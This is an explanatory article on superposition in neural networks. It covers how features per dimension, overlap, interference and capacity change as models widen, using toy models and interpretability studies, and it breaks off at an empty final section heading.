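# Feature entanglement and feature count as neural networks grow

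## Features, model size and the question about scale

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. These lists appear to represent more features, or separate properties of the input, than they have numbers. The features therefore share numbers and interfere with one another, which researchers call entanglement. Nobody yet knows for certain whether entanglement decreases or increases as networks grow, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes to understand a large model by listing the features it represents.

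### Neurons, width and parameter count

A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and then usually applies a simple function to each result. The most important such function below is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron. If the fourth number in a layer of an image classifier rises whenever the picture contains a curve, the fourth neuron is a curve detector, and image models do contain such neurons.

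The width of a layer, m, is the number of positions in its list. It is also the number of dimensions available to the layer, since a list of m numbers specifies a point in m-dimensional space. The parameter count, by contrast, is the total number of weights and other adjustable values that training sets across the whole network. A table connecting one list of m numbers to another has m² entries, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count if the number of layers stays the same.

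Real models behave this way. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models in eight sizes, all transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained on the same text in the same order. Five of the eight are enough to show the pattern. The parameter counts exclude the tables that convert words into vectors and back.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) |
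|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1,209 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2,518 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6,444 |

A model's parameter count can grow much faster than the room each layer has for features. Features within a layer share its width, which rises only tenfold across the whole family while parameters rise about six-hundredfold. Between the 410M and 1.4B models, depth is constant, width doubles and parameters increase by a factor of 4.0. Between 2.8B and 6.9B, width grows 1.6 times and parameters 2.56 times, which is 1.6 squared. The step from 1.0B to 1.4B adds 400 million parameters through eight more layers, with no increase in width.

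### Features as directions

Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in activation space. In the classic example, which uses word embeddings (the vectors that language models use for words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when its activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

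A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would include "cat plus car". "Any property a human can understand" would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network might find before chemists do. They settled, loosely, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The circularity is awkward for a question about scale because the definition assumes that a large enough network gives such properties their own neurons, which is close to what one wants to find out. A safer working definition is a property of the input that a network represents, usually along some direction.

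### Superposition and its symptom

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. When directions are perpendicular, a reading along one picks up nothing from the others. However, the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between features.

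*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A positive number means the first is present, a negative number means the second is, and the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and ignoring the second gives an expected error of p. When each feature appears in one input out of a hundred, sharing the number gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from storing one feature. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

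Researchers came to the idea of superposition while trying to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, since a layer with more features than neurons must give some neurons more than one feature.

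Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features do not interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while the angles between feature directions do not. Evidence about neurons is therefore only indirect evidence about superposition.

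Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of directions from a long list. The directions in the list are called latents, and only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, the activations for a picture of a dog's head would be rewritten as "floppy ear" plus "short golden fur" plus "snout". Shi and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million latents on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and still expected to be orders of magnitude short of everything the model represented. Each latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate is sometimes bad. Sparse autoencoders also leave the model itself unchanged. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they help to disentangle the representation without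 removing superposition from the model.

### The toy model

In a trained language model nobody has the true list of features, so nobody can check an estimate against it. Elhage and colleagues got round this by making the features up. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

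h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction of feature i in the narrow layer, and the column's length is near 1 if the network represents that feature and near 0 if it does not. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives one reading per feature, which measures how far h points along that feature's direction. The n-by-n table WᵀW therefore describes all the interference between features. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature registers in its own reading, and the off-diagonal entry in row i and column j shows how much of feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. The bias b shifts each reading up or down by a constant, and a slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small leaks. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenter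 chooses.

The ReLU is essential. Without it, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, because the interference from adding another feature always at least offsets the benefit of representing it.

With the ReLU, everything depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues open with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions:

- At 0% sparsity, with every feature active in every input, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three.
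- At 80% sparsity it represents four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth.
- At 90% sparsity it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

An idealised pentagon shows why. Its five feature directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart. Before any bias is added, switching on only feature 1 at full strength gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias reduces the 0.31s, leaving a usable copy of the input. When features 1 and 3 are both on at full strength, they read only 0.19 each before the bias, and the strongest reading, 0.62, comes from feature 2, which lies between them and is off.

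So the pentagon works when one feature is active but can fail badly when two are. With five independent features, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, about 26% at 80% sparsity, and every input at 0%. The network benefits from representing each extra feature, but the features interfere when they are active together, which happens less often when they are rarer.

Some of this may not carry over to real networks, because the toy network only has to reproduce its input, whereas a layer in a language model also has to compute with what it stores. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise, but were much less sure about the pentagons and the other geometric arrangements.

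### Does superposition go away with scale?

Elhage and colleagues included this among the open questions at the end of their 2022 paper: "Should we expect superposition to go away if we just scale enough?" They also asked what would have to be true of the features' importance and sparsity for the answer to be yes. Superposition might instead, they wrote, remain a constant fraction of the represented features or even increase with scale.

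A layer with at least as many dimensions as there are useful features can give each feature its own dimension, which is the hope behind the question. But the number of useful features may be enormous. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, whose names presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text). There are a great many facts of that kind.

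It helps to distinguish three numbers: the width m, the feature count n (the number of features in the data that would be useful to represent) and the represented features r (the number of those to which the network actually gives a direction). The essay on polysemanticity describes a world with 10 million features and a model of width 10,000. The model might represent only 10 of those features, in which case it would not need superposition, or it might represent a million, which is a hundred for every dimension. Crowding depends on r as well as m, so we can infer little about it from an increase in m alone.

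The 2022 question has two parts. If the set of features stays fixed and the network gets wider, do the features become less entangled? And does the set of features a network learns grow with the network, and if so, how fast?

Toy models suit the first question because the experimenter sets n. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 active per input, and varied only the width. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and wider ones represented more, until all 10,000 had directions. The number of features represented always exceeded the width, and the number per dimension peaked near the width at which the last features were added. Up to that point, widening the network let it represent more features but did not reduce crowding.

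Trained language models are harder to interpret because width, parameter count and the number of learned features can all change at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a layer of width 1,000 represents 20,000 features, or 20 per dimension. If the width doubles and the number of features stays the same, there are 10 per dimension, and the layer is less crowded. If the number of features also doubles, there are still 20. If it grows in proportion to the parameter count, which roughly quadruples, there are about 40, and the larger model is more crowded. Features per dimension is a crude measure of entanglement, but it shows how a "yes" to both questions could leave large models no easier to interpret than small ones.

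*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the pressure towards superposition does not disappear as models grow, because internet text has a long tail of concepts worth representing and the number of features a model must encode therefore grows with its capacity. The paper's evidence for this growth is that larger models require larger sparse autoencoders. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and one feature of the model can be split across several of them. A larger number of latents therefore need not mean that the model has learned more features.

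## What it means for features to be entangled

Features per dimension is one of at least four quantities that researchers call entanglement, and a wider network can lower one of them without lowering the others:

- Features per dimension, r/m, is the number of represented features divided by the width of the layer.
- Overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two feature directions. It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide or point in opposite ways.
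- Interference is what the other active features add to the reading of one feature on a particular input.
- Features per neuron is the number of unrelated features to which a single neuron responds.

The number of features per dimension and the overlap between features depend only on the feature directions. Interference also depends on which features fire together and how strongly. The number of features per neuron depends on how the directions are oriented relative to the neurons' axes.

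### Counting features per dimension and per neuron

Counting represented features requires a rule, because training leaves directions of many different lengths and a very short direction represents almost nothing. Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of feature i's direction. If k directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, r equals k. Three directions with lengths 1, 1 and 0.5 give r = 2.45, so the half-length direction counts as slightly less than half a feature.

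Shi and colleagues propose a stricter count, which includes only features that a decoder (a rule for reading features off the activations) can recover to a stated accuracy. The count then depends on the decoder. In the smallest case above, two features share a single number, one by adding 1 and the other by subtracting 1. If each feature fires on one input in a hundred, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. At a required accuracy of 90%, this layer holds two features per dimension with the ReLU decoder and none with a linear one.

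The number of features per neuron is easier to observe but harder to interpret. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of a small language model by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. This average does not show that the model has 3.6 features per dimension. The pair of perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, for example, has two features per neuron but only one per dimension.

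This can also happen without rotation. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by working with x + y and x − y, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The essay describes a network with four neurons that learned to do roughly this. Each neuron responds to both x and y, so an observer who expects one neuron per input would call it polysemantic, even though the network has more neurons than the problem has dimensions. Chance can also make neurons polysemantic. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron anyway, and training with noise or with a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there.

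Researchers often label a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. A count of features per neuron may therefore partly reflect how readily people find patterns.

### The smallest possible overlap

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. The Welch bound, which comes from a 1974 paper on correlations between signals, gives the least overlap possible on average. For r directions of equal length in m dimensions, with r greater than m,

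mean overlap ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

To prove the bound, we give every feature direction length 1 and write the cosine between each pair in an r × r table. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain special directions) add up to r. Because the feature directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m × (r/m)² = r²/m. The squares of all the table's entries have the same sum. Subtracting the r ones on the diagonal leaves at least r(r − m)/m, and dividing by the r(r − 1) remaining entries gives the bound.

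The pentagon from the toy model meets this bound exactly. With five features in two dimensions, the smallest possible mean overlap is 0.375. Each feature in the pentagon has an overlap of about 0.10 with each of its two neighbours and about 0.65 with each of the other two features, which gives a mean of 0.375. Overlap can therefore vary widely between pairs even when the mean is as low as possible.

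When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average overlap of directions chosen at random. The bound then barely depends on the number of features. If a layer of width 500 goes from representing 10,000 features to representing a million, the number of features per dimension rises from 20 to 2,000, but the smallest possible mean overlap only rises from 0.0019 to 0.0020.

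If features greatly outnumber dimensions and their directions are spread about evenly, mean overlap falls roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width, whether or not a wider layer represents more features. So a smaller mean overlap in a larger model is not evidence that that model has fewer features per dimension.

### From overlap to interference

A small overlap does little harm if one other feature is active, but the contributions of many active features add up. Each active feature j adds its own strength multiplied by the cosine between its direction and that of the feature we want to read. If the cosines are as often positive as negative and the features fire independently, the contributions partly cancel and their variances add. Guo and colleagues therefore approximate the variance of the interference as

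variance = E × (mean squared activation) × (mean overlap)

where E is the number of active features that the network represents. They use the Welch bound for the mean overlap, which amounts to assuming that training spreads the directions as evenly as possible.

Take their setting of 10,000 features with an average of 50 active at a time, and assume that the network represents them all. An active feature's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so its mean is 1 and its mean square is 4/3. The formula then gives:

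| Width | Features per dimension | Smallest mean overlap | Standard deviation of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 0.0019 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.16 |
| 8,000 | 1.25 | 0.000025 | 0.04 |

At width 2,000, an overlap of 0.0004 means a typical pair of directions is within about one degree of perpendicular. The interference is still 0.16, about a sixth of the strength of an average active feature, because it combines 50 contributions.

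The practical difference between widths can be much greater than the difference in standard deviation. If interference follows a bell curve, as Guo and colleagues assume, then at width 500 an inactive feature reads above 1 about once in every 400 inputs. With 9,950 inactive features, about 25 would look at least as strong as an average active feature on a typical input, when only 50 features are active. At width 2,000, the same false reading would have to be six standard deviations from the mean, which would almost never happen. Guo and colleagues warn that the bell curve overestimates these extreme readings, so 25 is probably too high. A trained network also reduces false readings with a negative bias, but this weakens the true readings.

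The figure for width 8,000 depends heavily on the assumption that features are spread evenly. With random directions, the mean overlap would be 1/8,000 instead of 1/40,000, and the standard deviation would be 0.09 instead of 0.04. The assumption hardly matters at width 500, where random directions give a standard deviation of 0.37, because spreading features evenly barely reduces overlap when there are 20 per dimension. Spreading them evenly starts to help when the layer is nearly wide enough to give each feature its own dimension.

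The formula also connects interference to features per dimension. If each of r features fires with probability p, then E = rp, and when r is much larger than m the variance is roughly

(r/m) × p × (mean squared activation)

So crowding does harm in proportion to how often the crowded features fire. Return to the layer of width 500 that goes from 10,000 features to a million. If the new features fire as often as the old ones, the number active at once rises from 50 to 5,000 and the standard deviation of interference rises tenfold, from 0.36 to 3.7, which would make the readings useless. If all the features become rarer, so that 50 are still active on average, it stays at about 0.37. The two layers have the same features per dimension and the same mean overlap. (How much of a dimension each feature receives is a separate matter, since frequent features tend to receive more room and therefore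 suffer less interference than rare ones.)

### Features that fire together

The calculation above assumes that features fire independently, but real features do not. For example, rain and umbrellas tend to appear in the same texts, so their features tend to fire together. When features are correlated, their overlap is a poor guide to how much they interfere with each other.

Two features with the maximum overlap can disturb each other less than thousands of features with hardly any. The two features that share a single number point in opposite directions, so they have the maximum overlap of 1. With a ReLU, they disturb each other only when both fire. If each fires independently on one input in a hundred, both fire on one input in ten thousand. In the layer of width 2,000, the overlap is 0.0004, but almost every reading on every input is slightly off before the ReLU and bias are applied.

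But if the same two features always fire together with equal strength, they cancel every time and no decoder can recover them. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. A ReLU decoder recovers each feature perfectly when it fires alone, but when all three fire equally, their directions add up to zero. The directions, and therefore their overlaps, are the same whether or not the features can be recovered.

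Sharing a direction can help when features often fire together. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value f and are stored in one dimension along the same direction, each with length 0.71. The reading of either feature is half its own value plus half the other's, which comes to f, the correct value. The half from the other feature is interference, and without it the reading would be only f/2.

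Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that networks learn solutions of this kind from real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which ones appeared in each chunk of text. They trained the toy model on these lists. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, but they are correlated as in ordinary writing. In the trained network, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" partly align, so "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas", which is useful because texts that mention one often mention the other.

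Such sharing can also cause mistakes, for instance when a text mentions December but has nothing to do with Christmas. The network still needs the ReLU to remove these false readings. The arrangement of the months can also help prevent them. Their directions form a rough circle, so when a text mentions all twelve, as a calendar does, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

Whether a network uses correlations in this way depends on its width and how it was trained. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposed pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the circle disappeared. In the experiment with Wikipedia words,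 words with related meanings formed clear clusters at width 200 and weaker ones at width 800. The clusters became clear again at width 800 when they added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

Weight decay has this effect because sharing uses less weight. If each of 10,000 words has a direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000. A solution that uses only the main patterns of correlation needs a total equal to the width, which is 200 in the narrower network. Since developers usually train language models with weight decay, some of the overlap in those models may be there because it is useful.

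*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between two reasons for features to share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share dimensions because they almost never come up in the same text. This is a form of compression that someone trying to understand the network would like to undo. The days of the week might share dimensions because the network has to represent their order, so undoing the overlap would lose information.

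The main example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The mean overlap is 0.175, close to the Welch minimum of 0.167, but this average doesn't show that the features form two separate groups. Any two of rock, paper and scissors have an overlap of 0.25, heads and tails have an overlap of 1, and features from different groups have an overlap of 0.

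Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups from the matrix WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension and does not depend on the order in which the features are listed. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line. In this example, each eigenvalue equals the number of features per dimension in that part of the space, since the triangle has three features in two dimensions and the line has two features in one. The figure for the whole layer, 5/3 features per dimension, does not show this difference.

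### Features that are not single directions

All the measures so far assume that a feature is a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one dimension. They test whether rotating and shifting a feature can split it into simpler parts. The latitude and longitude of a place would count as two features if they vary independently. Dog breed would split into one feature per breed, because each dog has only one breed. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

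They searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents that point in similar directions and examining the shape of each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger language model, they found circles for days and months. When the researchers altered the circles inside Mistral 7B and another model, Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to calendar arithmetic questions changed in ways that suggested the models were using the circles to calculate.

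How entangled features are depends on what counts as one feature, even when the activations are identical. The days of the week, arranged in a circle in two dimensions, can be counted as seven features or as one. Counting each day separately gives 3.5 features per dimension, with a mean overlap of at least 0.42. Counting the whole circle as one feature gives half a feature per dimension and leaves nothing within the circle to disentangle. The same choice arises for months. Prieto and colleagues began with twelve separate word features and obtained a circle from their correlations, whereas Engels and colleagues treat a circle of months as a single feature.

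Engels and colleagues solve part of this difficulty by extending the idea of overlap from directions to flat subspaces such as planes. They require every direction in one subspace to be nearly perpendicular to every direction in the other. We can then ask whether the circle of days interferes with the circle of months. But this does not determine how many features there are, so anyone calculating r/m still has to choose how to count them.

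Each of these circles lies in a flat plane, so they are linear in that sense, but other features might not be linear at all. The essay on polysemanticity cites an experiment in which researchers multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by a constant. If features are directions, this should make every feature stronger without changing which ones are present. But the network sometimes changed its label for the picture, for example from cougar to fire screen. This suggests that some features are not linear but doesn't prove it, because later layers have fixed biases and may respond differently to unusually strong activations even if every feature is linear.

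In theory, a network could use a more extreme scheme, such as memorising data by packing it into the binary digits of a number and extracting the digits one by one, with nothing in its activations that resembles a feature direction. Known constructions of this type often need weights so large or so small that training is unlikely to produce them. According to the essay, linear features plausibly account for the vast majority of what networks do. A nonlinear feature, however, has no direction whose length or overlap one could measure, so r/m would exclude it and the Welch bound would not apply to it.

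## How feature sparsity differs from feature capacity

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data, while feature capacity is the fraction of a dimension, from 0 to 1, that a network's layer devotes to it. The name of an obscure medieval bishop is equally rare whichever network processes the text. A narrow network may not represent the name at all, a wider one may represent it in dimensions shared with other features, and a very wide one may give it a dimension of its own.

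Sparsity alone does not make features share space. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models with as many dimensions as features, in which every feature got its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels tested. When there were twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features already shared space at 30% sparsity.

### Other things that can be sparse

A layer's activations are sparse if few of its neurons are nonzero on a given input. Features can be sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, without making the activations sparse. If 50 rare features fire on the same input and their directions have components along every neuron, nearly every neuron will be nonzero. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between how rarely features are active and how often neurons are. Mixture-of-experts models exploit the same gap by running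 only a fraction of their neurons on each input, so Elhage and colleagues expected these models to have less superposition.

A network's weights are sparse if most of them are zero. This is a property of the network's connections, and it can be true whether features are rare or common.

A feature can also be concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many, which is separate from its capacity. For example, in the earlier pair of perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, neither feature has a neuron to itself, but each has a full dimension.

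### Measuring capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, including its length, and the sum runs over all features, i included. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality". A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In a pair of equal and opposite directions each has 1/2, and in the pentagon from the toy model each has 2/5. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, Cᵢ is also the share of the variation in a feature's reading, before the bias and ReLU, that comes from the feature itself. In the pentagon, 40% is signal and 60% is interference.

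The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the width. The n-by-n matrix WᵀW has entries wᵢ · wⱼ, and if we rescale its row i to length 1, Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry. The rows all lie in a space V of at most m dimensions, because the feature directions span at most m dimensions. The i-th entry of a unit vector in V cannot be larger than the length of the i-th coordinate unit vector's projection onto V, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. Each vector in an orthonormal basis of V contributes 1 to the sum of these n squared lengths, so the sum equals the dimension of V, which is at most m.

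The capacities of a layer's features can add up to less than its number of dimensions. Two equally long directions 45 degrees apart in a plane have capacities of 2/3 each, which leaves a third of the plane's capacity unused. Five equally long directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have capacities of 2/5 each, which add up to the full 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a layer uses all its capacity only if its features fall into mutually perpendicular groups, each spread evenly over its own part of the space.

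A network can represent a feature even when the feature's capacity is small. In the most crowded case in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 160 features shared 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity. Each had a capacity of about 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have classed all 160 as dropped. Yet the average squared length of their directions was 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature that has a dimension to itself. Doubling the length of every direction leaves every capacity unchanged, so one has to check lengths separately.

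Other authors use "capacity" differently, and Shi and colleagues list seven meanings. The measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) depends on activations, so it assigns more capacity to features that fire more often or more strongly. Changing the data without changing the weights can change this measure but not Cᵢ. The measure therefore mixes sparsity with capacity, which this comparison needs to keep separate.

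### How training divides the room

Since capacities add up to at most m, a layer has a limited budget. Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the training loss, and call the reduction in loss per extra unit the marginal benefit. If two features share space and one has the higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the minimum, then, all features that share space must have the same marginal benefit. Scherlis and colleagues derive three possible outcomes:

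- The network ignores a feature if even the first sliver of capacity would bring less than this common level.
- It gives a feature part of a dimension if the marginal benefit reaches the common level somewhere between 0 and 1.
- It gives a feature a full dimension if even the last sliver brings more than the common level.

Features also share a dimension only if there are diminishing returns to giving a feature more of it. If each additional fraction of a dimension helps more than the last, giving the whole dimension to one feature is better than splitting it between two, so the network either fully represents or ignores each feature.

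Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a small network that has to compute the sum of its features' squares, each multiplied by an importance vᵢ. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up the results. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first part of the error comes from giving features the wrong weight, and the second comes from interference. The kurtosis, κ, is the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when rare large values account for more of the variation. If a feature is zero except with probability p, and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then κ = 9/(5p). Rarer features therefore increase the penalty for giving a feature the wrong weight relative to the penalty for interference.

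After the lengths have adjusted, the marginal benefit of capacity C is twice the square of

(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)C + 2)

If κ is above 3, which here means a firing probability below 0.6, this expression falls from (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 at C = 0 to vᵢ at C = 1. At higher firing probabilities, returns don't diminish and features don't share dimensions. If λ is the value of this expression when the budget runs out, the network gives a full dimension to each feature with an importance above λ and ignores those below 2λ/(κ − 1). Features between these thresholds share dimensions. At a firing probability of 10%, κ is 18, so the most important feature that shares can be 8.5 times as important as the least important one. At 1%, it can be about 90 times as important.

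### What sparsity and width do to the allocation

Take eight features whose importances halve at each step, from 1 down to 1/128. The formulas give these allocations:

| Firing probability | Width | Full dimension | Shared | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

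At a fixed width, making all the features rarer lets the network represent more of them in shared space. At a fixed firing probability, extra width lowers λ and moves both cut-offs down the list, the one for getting a full dimension and the one for being represented at all. When the width increases from two dimensions to four at a firing probability of 10%, the second and third features get full dimensions, the fourth goes from 0.07 of a dimension to 0.67, and the fifth and sixth are no longer ignored. The second, third and fourth features share space in the narrower network, while the fourth, fifth and sixth share space in the wider one.

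Whether sharing fades with width depends on how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next. If it halves each time, three features share space however long the list is, until the width is close to the number of features. Those three make up a smaller fraction of the represented features as width grows. If importance instead falls in inverse proportion to rank, so that the hundredth feature is a hundredth as important as the first, the same formulas give a constant fraction of features sharing space. At a firing probability of 10%, the features that share space run from some rank to 8.5 times that rank. About 88% of represented features then share space at any width, with about 3.5 features per dimension, as long as there are more features to add. These cases match two of the possibilities Elhage and colleagues raised in their question about scale.

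The numbers are specific to the quadratic model, but the three outcomes also appear in the ReLU toy model. Elhage and colleagues trained it with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored the two in opposite directions, or gave the second the whole dimension. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two models and found the same broad pattern, with two differences. In the ReLU model, a feature's capacity stays at about 1/2 over a wide range of conditions, because opposed pairs work so well. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the ReLU model also shares space even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others.

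The models also differ in how they allocate capacity to equally important features. The quadratic model, with κ above 3, gives each feature m/n of a dimension, while the narrow ReLU networks of Guo and colleagues kept some features and dropped the rest. This would make sense if a very small share of capacity were nearly useless in the ReLU model because interference overwhelms the signal.

Making all features rarer reduces the loss from sharing dimensions, but making one feature rarer than the others leaves it with less capacity. Scherlis and colleagues keep every feature's variance at 1, so a rarer feature is stronger when it fires. In the ReLU toy model, the active values keep the same range, so a rare feature contributes less to the loss and the network gains less from representing it. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, and changed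 the frequency of one. When it fired more often, the other directions moved away from it. When it fired less often, they moved towards it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposed pairs. Guo and colleagues saw the same preference for frequent features at a larger scale, with 10,000 features.

Image models show a hint of the first effect. Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and suggest this is because complex features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it concerns neurons rather than feature directions.

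### How many dimensions the active features need

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero. A layer of width m poses the same problem, since it keeps m weighted sums of n features, of which only k are active. In several standard settings, recovery is possible when m is at least of order

k log(n/k)

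and impossible when it is of lower order.

Part of the reason is counting. There are roughly (n/k)ᵏ ways to choose which k of n features are active, and the logarithm of that number is k log(n/k). If each of the m sums has limited precision, it can distinguish only so many possibilities, so the number of sums has to grow with the logarithm. (With unlimited precision, as Shi and colleagues point out, counting alone gives no limit.)

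We can get the same formula, with a constant factor of 8, from interference and a crude method of reading features. Suppose active features have strength 1 and random directions, and we call a feature active when its reading exceeds one half. Interference on an inactive feature then has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). If it follows a bell curve, the chance of a false reading is at most about e^(−m/8k). We therefore expect no more false readings than the k true ones once m reaches 8k ln(n/k), where ln is the natural logarithm.

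The width needed also depends on how reliably features must be recovered. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that when k of n features are active, width of order k log n is enough for a linear readout to work with high probability on a given input. If one linear readout has to work for every possible combination of k active features, the known constructions that Shi and colleagues review need width of order k² log n. With 10,000 features and 50 active, that is about 23,000 dimensions before any constant factor, more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own dimension. Networks only have to do well on the inputs they usually get, so the k log n requirement is probably the relevant one.

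A single layer followed by a ReLU is a weaker decoder than the algorithms of compressed sensing, so it is unlikely to succeed where they cannot. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the compressed sensing bound as an upper limit on superposition. Guo and colleagues found that the critical width, at which their toy model starts to represent every feature, grows according to the same formula.

### More features, or more active features?

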